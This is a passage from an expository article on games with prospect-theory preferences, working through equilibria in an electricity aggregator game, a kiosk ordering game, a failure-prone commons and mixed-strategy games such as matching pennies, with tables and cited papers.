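p = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ξⱼ + (2a/N²)S, where rᵢⱼ = qⱼ v′(Jᵢⱼ) / Σₖ qₖ v′(Jᵢₖ).

This is the old condition with each probability multiplied by v′, the slope of the value function at the corresponding payoff, and the results rescaled to add up to one. Users still believe the original probabilities, but they value an extra dollar more in some outcomes than in others.

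A strictly concave value function is steeper at low payoffs, so changes in payoff count for more there. A user who has bought too little gets the low payoff when the price is high, so the high price gets more weight and the weighted average price is above 40. A user who has bought too much gets the low payoff when the refund is low, so their weighted average is below 40. A user who has bought exactly what they will consume gets the same payoff at either price, so their average stays at 40.

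Proposition 7 follows almost immediately. If a user with a strictly concave v has a shortfall in an old equilibrium, the old condition held with an average price of ξ̄. The tilted average is higher, so the user now gains by buying more ahead. A user with a surplus would gain by buying less. In the equilibrium where Ann buys 5 and Bo buys 2, each is 2 units short, and the high price leaves each 80 worse off than the low one. With the exponential value function v(z) = 1 − e^(−λz) and a λ of only 0.001, the tilt raises the high price's probability from 0.75 to 0.765. The tilted average price is 40.6, so another unit bought ahead is worth about 0.6 more than it costs, and these purchases are no longer an equilibrium.

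Strictly convex functions have the same effect with the tilt reversed (Proposition 9). Krishnan K.S. and colleagues infer that functions concave for gains and convex for losses will also remove most of the old equilibria, but neither proof covers such functions.

The 2025 paper calls an equilibrium "symmetric" for a user if all random prices give that user the same value, so the user bears no price risk. This happens exactly when xᵢ = yᵢ. Players can act differently in such an equilibrium, although "symmetric" usually means that they all do the same thing. For example, Ann buying 7 and Bo buying 4 is symmetric for both of them.

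This remains an equilibrium when p = ξ̄ (Proposition 6). There is then no tilt and no collective shortfall, so both sides of the condition equal ξ̄. If v is concave as well as increasing, no other purchase is better. At any other price, the old equilibria have a nonzero total shortfall, so somebody bears risk. Corollary 8 combines these facts to show that, if every v is strictly concave, the old and new sets share only the point where everyone buys their target when p = ξ̄, and share no equilibrium at any other price.

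A single user who cares only about average money changes the outcome. Suppose Ann's value function is strictly concave, Bo's is linear, and the price is still 41. Bo's condition keeps the total at 7. Ann's condition can then hold only if her tilted average is 40, so she must buy her full 7 units and Bo buys nothing. If the roles are reversed, Bo buys 4 and Ann buys 3. In both cases one old equilibrium survives, and the user with the linear function bears all the risk. In larger groups, each additional user with a strictly concave function removes one dimension from the set of surviving equilibria. When only one user with a linear function is left, the set is a single point.

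### The equilibria that replace the old ones

The old equilibria disappear, but the game still has equilibria. Theorem 5 identifies them when all users have the same a, the same fixed price and the same exponential value function. With this function, any part of the payoff that does not depend on the random price cancels out of the tilt, leaving rᵢⱼ proportional to qⱼe^(λsᵢξⱼ). The tilted average price, F(sᵢ), therefore depends only on the user's own shortfall, and it rises with it. Since everyone faces the same p and S, everyone must have the same F and so the same shortfall s. The equilibrium condition becomes

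p − (2a/N)s = F(s).

The left side falls as s rises and the right side rises, so they are equal at only one value of s. Each price therefore has a single equilibrium instead of a whole hyperplane of them. Uniqueness also holds when users differ in a, λ or price. The total S determines each user's shortfall, and each shortfall shrinks as S grows, so at most one S can equal the sum of the shortfalls.

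The simulations use λ = 0.1. At a price of 41, the equation gives s = 0.034, so Ann buys 6.97 units and Bo buys 3.97. Their total is 10.93, far from the 7 they would buy if they maximized average money. The next table shows solutions to the same equation for smaller values of λ.

| λ | Ann buys | Bo buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average money) | any split | any split | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 5.11 | 2.11 | 7.23 |
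| 0.001 | 5.74 | 2.74 | 8.49 |
| 0.01 | 6.71 | 3.71 | 10.41 |
| 0.1 | 6.97 | 3.97 | 10.93 |

The number of equilibria drops to one as soon as λ is positive, but the total changes gradually. The large change in the total comes from extreme risk aversion. A user with λ = 0.1 would refuse a coin toss that might cost them 7 dollars, however much they could win, even though Ann's electricity costs her more than 280 dollars. With λ = 0.001, a user would refuse regardless of the prize only if the possible loss were above 693 dollars, and the total is about 8.5.

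As λ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches purchases of 5 and 2, the old equilibrium in which Ann and Bo have equal shortfalls. Which old equilibrium it approaches depends on how risk averse Ann and Bo are relative to one another. If Ann's λ is three times Bo's and both are tiny, her shortfall is a third of his, so they buy about 6 and 1. Modellers sometimes create this effect on purpose. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on coordination games, add a small strictly concave term to the shared benefit so that the game has only one equilibrium.

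Example 2 in the 2025 paper replaces the exponential function with a quadratic one whose slope is v′(z) = cz + d. When p = ξ̄ and bᵢ − ξ̄yᵢ < −d/c for every user, the only equilibrium is for everyone to buy their target. The proof sums the users' first-order conditions and shows that if the total shortfall were nonzero, a positive number would equal a negative one. If the quadratic is concave (c < 0), the inequality only requires that v is still rising at the payoff from buying the target.

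The value functions need not be quadratic. Let p = ξ̄ and let every v be increasing and strictly concave. If the group bought too little, the penalty would make every user willing to buy ahead unless their tilted average were below ξ̄. But a tilted average below ξ̄ means that the user has bought too much, so every user would have a surplus, which contradicts the group's shortfall. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out a collective surplus. So S = 0, and each tilted average must equal ξ̄, which means that no user has a shortfall or a surplus.

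### What happens to the fixed price

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues also let the aggregator choose the fixed price, anticipating the users' equilibrium, under two different objectives. The first, Np² − Σsᵢ², rewards a high price and penalises differences between each user's purchase and consumption. The second is the sum of the users' payoffs. With exponential users and prices restricted to the range 1 to 50, the best price is 50 under the first objective and 1 under the second. They conclude that irrationality raises the price in one case and lowers it in the other.

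The two-user comparison does not support this. If Ann and Bo maximise average money and settle on equal shortfalls, the first objective is highest at a price of 53.3, so the aggregator would again choose the ceiling of 50, as the paper acknowledges. The paper gives no expected-payoff price for the second objective with two users, but its formula reduces to 20 − 11p, so the lowest permitted price is best. Both tariffs are therefore the same as in the expected-payoff benchmark.

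The users behave very differently at these tariffs, however. At a price of 1, buying extra electricity for a refund of at least 10 is a sure profit. Users who maximise average money each buy 78 units more than they need, and the shared penalty cancels the entire profit, leaving them an average of 9 between them. Exponential users treat the refund as almost certainly 10, although it averages 40, so they buy only 18 extra units each and together average 1,089. Risk aversion makes the group richer here because it limits the extra buying that hurts everyone.

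In larger groups, the two objectives do lead to different tariffs. For five users like Ann and five like Bo, with no limits on purchases or prices, the best price under the first objective rises from 40.4 with average money to about 50.5 with λ = 0.1. Under the second, it falls from 39.9 to about 6.2. These directions match the paper's conclusions, but they depend heavily on the choice of objectives. The first rewards a high price even if nobody buys at it. The second leaves out the aggregator's own losses, even though at a price of 6.2 the aggregator would be selling units that it refunds at an average of 40.

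In a second set of simulations, the value function is partly linear and partly logarithmic. Where all of a user's possible payoffs fall on the linear part, there is no tilt, and some of the old equilibria reappear at a price of 40. The aggregator's best prices are now 65 (the new ceiling) and 5. The price of 65 is an increase over 53.3, but the price of 5 cannot be a reduction, because the lowest permitted price was already the best with two users who maximise average money.

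### How much of this is prospect theory

Without probability weighting, the users in the theorems on concave functions are risk averse. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, shows that greater risk aversion enlarges the set of rationalizable strategies, those a player can justify by some belief about rational opponents. This does not contradict the loss of a continuum, because Weinstein holds fixed how players rank the combinations of pure actions. In the electricity game, each combination contains a lottery over prices, so curvature changes that ranking.

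Curvature unrelated to risk can also remove the continuum, which exists only because each user's own payments are exactly linear in the amount they buy. If users maximise average money but each also has a handling cost of 0.15sᵢ², the only equilibrium at a price of 41 is for Ann to buy 5.75 and Bo 2.75, almost the same as with λ = 0.001. A model with a continuum of equilibria is therefore sensitive to psychological effects, since almost any curvature will remove most of the equilibria.

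Loss aversion without curvature can preserve or eliminate the continuum of equilibria, depending on the reference point. Suppose v is straight except for a kink at the reference point, so that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If the reference point is zero, Ann's and Bo's payoffs are losses at both random prices, because their bills far exceed the benefit of 10. The payoffs therefore all lie on the same straight segment of v, so there is no tilt, and every split of 7 with non-negative purchases is still an equilibrium at a price of 41.

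Suppose each user's reference point is their payoff when both buy their full targets, which is −277 for Ann and −154 for Bo. For each unit Ann leaves unbought, she gains 31 if the random price is low and loses 9 if it is high. On average she gains 1, but with losses weighted by 2.25 the change in value is 0.25(31) − 0.75(2.25)(9) = −7.4. Buying more than her target is even worse. The same holds for Bo, so buying their full targets of 7 and 4 is an equilibrium, and none of the non-negative splits of 7 is.

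Probability weighting can push purchases in the opposite direction from concavity. Suppose v is linear with a reference point of zero, but users weight probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses. A user with a shortfall then gives the 75% chance of the high price a weight of only 0.63, so the random price seems to average about 35. A fixed price of 41 looks expensive by comparison, and if purchases cannot be negative, Ann and Bo both buy nothing ahead, whereas concavity with λ = 0.1 raised their total from 7 to almost 11. The theorems on concave functions therefore do not establish even the direction of the effect for a user who has a concave v and also weights probabilities.

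Risk aversion can also increase the number of equilibria. *On risk averse competitive equilibrium* (Gerard, Leclere and Philpott, 2017) describes an electricity market in which a producer generates some power in advance and can add more later at an uncertain cost. The market has one equilibrium when participants are risk-neutral and their objectives are strictly concave. It has three in an example with a risk-averse producer, who judges each plan by its worst average over a set of probability distributions. Each of the three is the risk-neutral equilibrium for a different set of probabilities, so risk aversion again acts by tilting the probabilities. The worst distribution depends on market prices, which depend on production, and several combinations can be consistent. The participants take prices as given, so these are not Nash equilibria like those in Ann and Bo's game, but the example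 shows that concavity alone does not guarantee uniqueness.

Gerard and colleagues also found that standard methods located only some of the three equilibria, even from many starting points. The simulations with the partly linear value function may therefore also have missed some equilibria. In these simulations, users start from random points and repeatedly adjust their purchases in whichever direction raises their own value. The 2025 paper does not prove global convergence for this method, a gap that Krishnan K.S. and colleagues address with later algorithms for related games.

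## Existence and computation when strategies are continuous

The standard proof that an equilibrium exists relies on each player's payoff having a single peak as that player's choice varies. A value function that is convex for losses can create several peaks, and the proof then fails. A method that adjusts a choice step by step stops when no small change helps. If the payoff has a single peak, that choice is a best response, but if it has several, the method may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

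### Why the standard proof needs a single peak

In finite games, mixed strategies ensure that the set of best responses has no gaps. When players choose a number, such as a quantity or a price, and do not mix, the absence of gaps depends on the shape of their payoffs. The usual existence theorem assumes that each player chooses from a closed, bounded interval, that payoffs are continuous, and that each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own choice. A quasi-concave payoff never falls and then rises again as the choice increases. The best responses therefore form an unbroken interval, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

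Without uncertainty, prospect theory keeps single-peaked payoffs single-peaked, because an increasing value function does not move the peaks. With uncertainty, the value of a choice is a sum of terms, one for each outcome, and a sum of single-peaked curves can have several peaks. A sum of concave curves is concave, so an increasing concave value function applied to concave payoffs would avoid this problem. But prospect theory's value function is convex for losses, so the sum is no longer guaranteed to be concave. The value function also has a kink at the reference point. If losses are steeper than gains, the kink does not harm concavity, but the function has no derivative there, so ordinary first-order conditions fail.

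Suppose Ann now stocks a kiosk for a fixed daily wage, which is her reference point. Dry and wet days are equally likely, and customers want 16 crates of drinks on a dry day and 4 on a wet day. Her employer deducts 1 dollar for each crate she is short, and she pays Bo a storage fee for each crate left over. Bo sets the fee at the same time as Ann places her order. The table shows how Ann values different orders, using the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities.

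| Crates ordered | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average money, fee 0.90 | −10.00 | −6.00 | −5.85 | −5.70 | −5.55 | −5.40 | −9.00 |
| Value, fee 0.90 | −16.72 | −10.02 | −10.47 | −10.41 | −10.05 | −9.13 | −15.24 |
| Value, fee 1.10 | −16.72 | −10.02 | −11.00 | −11.36 | −11.42 | −10.90 | −18.18 |

Average money peaks only at 16 crates, but Ann's value peaks at both 4 and 16. Between these two peaks, each extra crate reduces her loss on dry days and increases it on wet days. Because her value function is convex for losses, she would rather have a large loss in one kind of weather and none in the other than a moderate loss in both.

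Bo maximises average income and also rents 27 − 15y places to other customers when the fee is y. His best fee is 0.90 if Ann orders 4 crates, 1.00 if she orders 10 and 1.10 if she orders 16. Ann's best order is 16 when the fee is below 1 and 4 when it is above 1. At a fee of 1, orders of 4 and 16 are equally good for her, and both are better than any order in between. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. If Ann maximised average money instead, she would be indifferent between all orders from 4 to 16 at a fee of 1, so an order of 10 and a fee of 1 would be an equilibrium.

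Probability weighting plays no part in this, so the same-curvature benchmark also has no pure equilibrium. It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which Ann orders 4 or 16 crates with equal probability and Bo charges 1 dollar. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues note that any game with continuous utilities and compact strategy sets has a mixed equilibrium.

### Local and critical equilibria

In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their strategy slightly. The kiosk game has two local equilibria, one where Ann orders 4 crates at a fee of 0.90 and one where she orders 16 at a fee of 1.10. Neither is a Nash equilibrium. In the first, ordering slightly more or fewer than 4 crates is worse for Ann, but ordering 16 would raise her value from −10.02 to −9.13.

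*Noncooperative Games with Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Fochesato, Pokou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a related kind of equilibrium, which later papers call a critical Nash equilibrium, exists when players apply prospect theory to their whole payoff. The paper replaces the derivative with the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink contains all the slopes between those on either side. Including all these slopes provides the convexity that the payoffs lack. In a critical Nash equilibrium, each player's set of slopes includes zero or, at the edge of the permitted range, a slope that points outwards.

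The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The random parameter takes values in a compact set.
- Each player's set of strategies is nonempty, compact and convex.
- The payoff and value functions are "definable", which rules out endless oscillation, and locally Lipschitz, which rules out infinite slopes.

The last condition excludes the 1992 value function, because the slope of x^0.88 becomes infinite at the reference point. Fochesato and colleagues use a logarithmic function instead, which is also convex for losses but has finite slopes.

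A critical equilibrium may not even be a local equilibrium. In the kiosk game, an order of 10 crates at a fee of 1 is a critical equilibrium because Ann's value has a slope of zero there. But 10 crates is her worst order between 4 and 16, giving her a value of −10.89, compared with −10.74 for 7 or 13 crates. With the logarithmic function, the same three combinations are critical, and still none is a Nash equilibrium.

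Fochesato and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent, in which players take small steps uphill based on random samples, converges to a critical equilibrium under mild further assumptions. That equilibrium may still be at Ann's lower peak.

The model represents probability weighting as a change to the random parameter's distribution, and this changed distribution doesn't depend on what the players do. Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), however, the weights depend on how the outcomes rank, and a player's choice can reverse the ranking. In the electricity game, for example, a high random price is the bad outcome for a user who bought too little but the good outcome for one who bought too much.

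Fochesato and colleagues use the price of irrationality to measure how much prospect-theory preferences cost the group. It is the group's payoff at a critical equilibrium divided by its payoff at an expected-payoff equilibrium. Both payoffs are sums of money, evaluated with the true probabilities. Each is a conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst part of the distribution, and a parameter sets how large that part is.

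The ratio is defined for a pair of equilibria, so a game with several critical equilibria can have several prices of irrationality. It can exceed one when irrationality helps, as in the electricity game at a price of 1, where the ratio of the group's average payoffs is 1,089/9 = 121.

The journal version, *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025), gives performance bounds for a class of aggregative games, where players affect each other only through an aggregate such as the average purchase. In the electricity application, Fochesato and colleagues find that the average purchase at any critical equilibrium approaches the average at the expected-payoff equilibrium as the number of users grows.

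This limit does not hold for every value function. In the previous section's electricity game, suppose the fixed price is 39 and the random price averages 40. With N users, those who maximise average money each buy about N units more than they need, up to the permitted maximum. Users with the exponential value function and λ = 0.1 never buy more than about 0.03 extra units each, however many of them there are. The gap between the averages therefore grows with N until the money maximisers reach the permitted maximum, then stays constant.

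### Applying prospect theory to part of the payoff

Pure equilibria are easier to guarantee if players apply prospect theory only to a private reward. In the two 2026 papers by Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, player i's payoff is

Jᵢ = aᵢB(x) + Vᵢ(xᵢ),

where B is a benefit that depends on everyone's choices, aᵢ > 0 is the weight player i gives it, and Vᵢ is the prospect-theory value of a random reward that depends only on i's own choice. Define the potential as

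Φ(x) = B(x) + V₁(x₁)/a₁ + … + V_N(x_N)/a_N.

If only player i changes their choice, the other players' V terms stay the same, so the change in Jᵢ is aᵢ times the change in Φ. This makes the game a weighted potential game. As in the expected-payoff version of the electricity game, a maximum of Φ is a pure equilibrium, and a maximum exists even if the value functions are convex for losses. The argument holds for any continuous Vᵢ, including one computed with full CPT weighting.

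The argument generally fails if players apply the value function to their whole payoff. Suppose Ann and Bo each choose between a safe option and a gamble. Both receive a shared benefit of 10 dollars if Ann gambles, and another 10 if Bo plays safe. Privately, Ann loses 5 if she plays safe, and 10 or 20 with equal probability if she gambles. Bo loses 15 if he plays safe, and nothing or 10 with equal probability if he gambles. The table shows Ann's value first, then Bo's, when each applies the 1992 value function to their total payoff.

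| | Bo: Safe | Bo: Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Safe** | 4.12, −9.27 | −9.27, −8.53 |
| **Ann: Gamble** | 3.79, 4.12 | −8.53, 3.79 |

In every cell, one player wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium. When Bo plays safe, the shared benefit puts Ann in the region of gains, where she avoids risk. When Bo gambles, Ann faces losses and prefers to gamble too. Ann's choice has the opposite effect on Bo, who prefers to gamble when she plays safe and to play safe when she gambles. CPT probability weighting changes the numbers, but the best responses still form a cycle.

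If the players instead value their private rewards separately and add the shared benefit in dollars, Ann prefers to play safe whatever Bo does, and Bo prefers to gamble, so that combination is the only equilibrium. Whether a pure equilibrium exists therefore depends on whether players keep the two parts of their payoff in separate mental accounts.

The highest peak of Φ can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. In their later 2026 paper, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues use minorization-maximization. In each round, a coordinator replaces Φ with a concave function that equals Φ at the current point and never exceeds it, then moves to that function's maximum. Φ never falls, but the process may end at a lower peak.

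Assuming the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition excludes this. The condition requires the potential to be steep wherever it is well below its maximum: half the squared slope, adjusted for the limits on the players' choices, must be at least a fixed multiple μ of the remaining gap to the maximum. The gap then shrinks by at least a constant fraction each round. If that fraction is 10%, less than 1% of the gap remains after 44 rounds. In a distributed version, players can hide their preferences by adding noise to their updates.

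The condition is weaker than strong concavity but still strict, because it requires every stationary point to be a global maximum. When only one player's choice varies, this rules out a second peak like Ann's. The condition also fails in a version of the electricity game with a fixed price of 40, in which users add the shared penalty in dollars and count their whole electricity bill as a loss. If there is no probability weighting and both users buy exactly what they need, the potential is stationary. But if Ann then buys one unit more and Bo one unit less, the penalty stays at zero and both take on price risk, which they like when facing losses. This raises the potential, so the stationary point is not a maximum.

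The earlier 2026 paper, on coordination games, instead makes the potential strictly concave by adding the small term from the previous section. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues show that the equilibrium selected this way is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Minorization-maximization converges to this equilibrium even if the value function has a kink, whereas best-response updates can stop elsewhere.

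These guarantees do not fully cover the 1992 value function, which has both a kink and a convex section. The coordination paper allows the kink but requires a concave potential, while the later paper allows convexity but assumes smooth functions.

### A shared resource that can fail

A pure equilibrium can also exist when players apply the value function to the whole payoff and the game has no such potential. In *Fragility of the Commons under Prospect-Theoretic Risk Attitudes*, Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2014) study people who invest in a common resource, such as a fishery, that becomes more likely to fail as their total investment grows. They prove that the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, even if the players have different risk preferences.

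Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes*, set out the model in detail. Each player has one unit of wealth and invests xᵢ of it in the shared resource and the rest safely. The reference point is the payoff from investing everything safely. If X is the total investment in the resource, it fails with probability p(X), and each unit invested counts as a loss of 1. Otherwise, each unit brings a gain of r(X). Without probability weighting, player i's value is

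xᵢ^α · f(X), where f(X) = r(X)^α[1 − p(X)] − k·p(X).

Here α is the exponent of the value function and k measures loss aversion. Both can differ between players.

The theorem assumes that p is convex and strictly increasing and reaches one at X = 1, that r is positive, concave and strictly monotonic, and that both are continuously differentiable. The value is not generally concave in xᵢ, but each player still has a single best response. Gains and losses have the same exponent, so the size of the investment factors out as xᵢ^α. At any positive best response, f is positive and falling, and the first-order condition gives

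xᵢ = αf(X)/[−f′(X)].

The right side decreases as X rises. Best responses are also continuous, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The equilibrium is unique because the investments players want to make fall as the total rises, so their sum can equal the total at only one level.

An earlier paper gives a formula for a simple case with a constant return b, a failure probability equal to X, and α = 1. Hota, Garg and Sundaram, in *Resource Sharing Games with Failures and Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes*, show that n identical players together invest

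X = [n/(n + 1)] · [b/(b + k)].

Loss aversion therefore makes failure less likely, and additional players make it more likely. As the number of players grows, the failure probability approaches twice the level a single investor would choose. The next table shows results for two cases, using this formula and the same first-order condition with the 1992 value and weighting functions.

| Chance that the resource fails | 2 players, return of 2 | 10 players, return of 10 |
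|---|---|---|
| Average money | 44% | 83% |
| Loss aversion only (k = 2.25) | 31% | 74% |
| Full value function, no weighting | 29% | 69% |
| CPT | 24% | 78% |

The value function lowers the risk in both cases. Probability weighting lowers it further with two players, because failure is fairly unlikely and they overweight it. With ten players, weighting raises the risk because they overweight the small chance that the resource survives and yields a large return. Hota and his coauthors leave weighting out of their analysis of the commons, so their uniqueness theorem does not cover the last row.

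Differences in loss aversion between players also raise the risk of failure. If the two players in the first case have α = 1 and loss-aversion indices of 1 and 3.5 instead of 2.25 each, the chance of failure rises from 31% to 34%, even though the average index is the same. The less loss-averse player makes 94% of the investment. The other player would invest nothing if their index were 4 or more. In an earlier abstract of the commons paper, Hota and colleagues report no clear trend when players differ in α instead.

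Even when the equilibrium is unique, raising a tax can have unexpected effects. Hota and Sundaram consider a tax on each unit invested in the resource. A higher tax never increases investment if the return falls as total investment rises, but it can if the return rises with total investment, as on a file-sharing network. In an example with three players, α = 0.15 and k = 1.2, raising the tax sometimes makes the resource more likely to fail. In another example, two players have different preferences, and total investment drops abruptly from 0.56 to 0.47 when the tax passes 1.583, because one player withdraws completely and the other makes up only part of the difference.

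Probability weighting alone can turn a Nash equilibrium into only a local one. *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, by Hota and Sundaram, analyses players who each spend between 0 and 1 on protecting a shared system. In one version, the probability of a successful attack is one minus their average investment. The size of the loss is fixed, so the value function does not affect the equilibria.

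Suppose there are two players, and full protection costs each of them 45% of what they would lose in an attack. If both minimise their average cost, the only equilibrium is for both to invest fully, which makes an attack impossible. Now suppose they weight probabilities with w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.4], a strong form of the curve that Hota and Sundaram use. When both invest fully, neither gains from a small cut, because the weight on an attack rises steeply from zero. But if one player invests nothing, the probability of an attack rises to 50%, which that player weights as only 0.42. The player saves 45% of the loss and values the added risk at only 42% of the loss, so they prefer to invest nothing. Full investment by both is therefore a local equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

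In this game's Nash equilibria, the two players invest a total of about 0.28, split between them in any way, and an attack succeeds with probability of about 86%. Probability weighting replaces a single equilibrium with a continuum, the reverse of what curvature did in the electricity game.

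## How probability weighting moves mixed equilibria

Probability weighting can matter even in a game without a chance move, because players may be unsure what the others will do. If Ann thinks Bo might take either of two actions, each of her actions is a lottery that depends on his choice, and she weights the probabilities of his actions as she would those of any chance event. Prospect theory does not change the pure equilibria of games with sure payoffs, so it can affect only the mixed ones.

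### Why a mixed equilibrium exists

Keskin and Metzger and Rieger both study mixed-action equilibria. Each player settles on a definite action, and the mixture describes what the others believe about that choice. An action's value is the CPT value of the lottery that the other players' mixtures create. The value of a mixture is then the ordinary average of the values of the actions in it:

Vᵢ(σ) = Σₐ σᵢ(a) · Vᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ).

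Here σᵢ(a) is the probability that player i takes action a, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' mixtures, and Vᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is the CPT value of action a against them. The weighting curve applies to the other players' probabilities but not to the player's own, so a mixture is a best response exactly when every action in it has the highest available value.

Keskin proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium under CPT, and Metzger and Rieger proved it for both PT and CPT. Nash's proof still works because a player's own probabilities enter linearly. The other players' probabilities pass through the weighting curve, but the curve is continuous, so an action that is strictly worse than another stays worse after a small enough change in those probabilities. The curve can have any continuous shape, whereas an earlier existence result by Klaus Ritzberger required it to be concave. Keskin assumed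 the same curve for gains and losses, but Phade and Anantharam point out that the proof also works with a separate curve for each.

Whether a player's payoff is linear in their own mixing probabilities depends on whether they weight those probabilities. In *On prospects and games* (Di Gaetano, Greco and Rindone, 2013), players who randomise deliberately do weight them, so a mixed equilibrium may not exist.

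The reference point may depend on the players' strategies, but the dependence must be continuous. In an example from Metzger and Rieger, a player chooses between sure payoffs of 1 and 2. The reference point is 1 if the smaller payoff has any probability, and 2 otherwise. Reducing that probability raises the player's value towards 1, but at zero the reference point jumps to 2 and the value drops, so there is no best mixture. In this example, the reference point changes as the player compares mixtures. Under Keskin's rule, which holds the reference point at its current value during the comparison, taking the payoff of 2 is an equilibrium.

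A jump in the reference point can also leave a game with no equilibrium under Keskin's rule. Suppose Ann chooses alone between the two options in Game A, 45 dollars for certain or an even chance of 100. Her reference point is 100 if her mixture gives the safe option a probability of at least one half, and 45 otherwise. She strictly prefers the gamble when her reference point is 100 and the safe option when it is 45, so every mixture includes an action that is not a best response to it. Suppose instead that the reference point rises linearly from 45 to 100 as the probability of the safe option rises from zero to one. She is then indifferent at a reference point of about 64 dollars, so a mixture with a 34% chance of the safe option is an equilibrium.

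When the reference point moves, CPT also requires v to be zero at that point. Otherwise an outcome's contribution would jump when it changed from a gain to a loss, because its weight would switch from the gain weighting curve to the loss weighting curve.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Ann and Bo each show one side of a coin. Ann earns 4 dollars if both show heads and 1 dollar if both show tails. Bo earns 1 dollar if the coins differ.

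| | Bo: heads | Bo: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell one player wants to switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let q be the probability that Bo shows heads, and let both players have a reference point of zero. Heads is then worth w⁺(q) · v(4) to Ann, and tails is worth w⁺(1 − q) · v(1). In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, w⁺(q) and w⁺(1 − q) have the same denominator, so their ratio is simply

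w⁺(q) / w⁺(1 − q) = [q / (1 − q)]^0.61.

Ann is indifferent when this ratio equals v(1)/v(4), which is 4^(−0.88). Bo's odds of showing heads are therefore

q / (1 − q) = 4^(−0.88/0.61) = 0.135,

and q is 0.12. Each action has only one non-zero payoff, so PT and CPT give the same answer.

Bo's prize is 1 whichever way the coins differ, so he is indifferent between heads and tails only if Ann is equally likely to show either, whatever his value function and weighting curve. Metzger and Rieger find that the mixed equilibrium also stays at one half in a symmetric game where both players earn 1 by choosing different actions.

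| How players value lotteries | Bo shows heads | Ann shows heads | Ann's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average money | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected utility, with v as the utility function | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Weighting only, v(x) = x | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CPT | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Ann's preferences determine Bo's mixture, because his probabilities must leave her indifferent between her actions. If Bo had CPT preferences and Ann maximised average money, he would show heads with probability 0.20. If they swapped preferences, he would show heads with probability 0.12.

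Curvature and weighting move this probability in opposite directions. Curvature makes 4 dollars worth only 3.39 times as much as 1 dollar, so heads becomes less attractive to Ann and Bo must show it more often to keep her indifferent. Weighting makes heads more attractive, because heads offers a large prize with a small probability, so Bo must show it less often. At q = 0.20, for example, Ann gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and the 80% chance a weight of 0.61.

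If the value function is x^α and the weighting parameter is γ, Bo's odds are 4^(−α/γ), so the balance between the two effects depends only on the ratio α/γ. When α and γ are equal, the effects cancel and q is 0.20, exactly as if Ann maximised average money. An experimenter who observed 0.20 could not tell the two cases apart. Changing the prize sizes would not help, because the odds would still depend on α and γ only through their ratio. With the 1992 estimates the ratio is 1.44, so weighting has the larger effect and q is below 0.20. The result does not depend much on the formula for the weighting curve. With w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.6], from an example in Phade and Anantharam, q is 0.13.

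The result is more sensitive to the reference point. Suppose Ann regards 1 dollar as normal, so that earning nothing is a loss. Heads now offers a chance of gaining 3 and a larger chance of losing 1, while tails either loses 1 or breaks even. Loss aversion alone raises q from 0.20 to 0.30, and adding curvature raises it to 0.32. Weighting still makes Bo show heads less often, lowering q to 0.25, but the full CPT equilibrium is now above the expected-payoff benchmark instead of below it.

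Curvature raises Ann's average earnings because Bo shows heads more often. This fits a broader finding by Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2*2 Games*, that moderate risk aversion is often beneficial in mixed equilibria. Probability weighting lowers her earnings by more than curvature raises them. Under CPT, she earns 0.48 on average from heads and 0.88 from tails, yet she values them equally. Bo wins half the time in every row, so he does not gain when her earnings fall.

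### When curvature and weighting agree

In a coordination game, the two effects can work in the same direction. Suppose the joint venture in the earlier example has no risk of its own, so that it pays 100 dollars for certain if both players join. Both-Safe and both-Joint are pure equilibria under any increasing value function, as long as the safe job pays between 0 and 100 dollars. Ann is willing to join only if she believes Bo will join with at least some probability q, and in the mixed equilibrium Bo joins with exactly that probability. With a reference point of zero, she is indifferent when w⁺(q) · v(100) equals the value of the safe payment.

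| How players value lotteries | Safe job pays 75 | Safe job pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average money | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility, with v as the utility function | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| CPT | 0.94 | 0.05 |

If the safe job pays 75, curvature slightly raises Ann's threshold, which is how likely Bo must be to join before she relies on him, and weighting raises it much further. Even a 90% chance that Bo will join gets a weight of only 0.71, so Ann treats small doubts about him as serious ones. If the safe job pays 10, she needs only a small chance that Bo will join, and she overweights that chance, so weighting lowers the threshold by more than curvature raises it. The 1992 curve for gains crosses w(p) = p at about one third, so weighting on its own makes Ann more cautious about relying on Bo when her threshold is above one third and less cautious when it is below.

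The players could still coordinate on either pure equilibrium. However, if Ann is 85% confident that Bo will join and the safe job pays 75, she joins under both benchmarks but takes the safe job under CPT. Prospect theory can therefore make an equilibrium much harder to reach without eliminating it.

### A theorem for two-by-two games

In both games, prospect theory moves the mixed equilibrium without adding or removing any. In their 2017 paper on the geometry of equilibria, Phade and Anantharam show that this holds generally if four conditions are met:

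- There are two players with two actions each.
- Every combination of actions gives each player a sure payoff.
- Both reference points are fixed.
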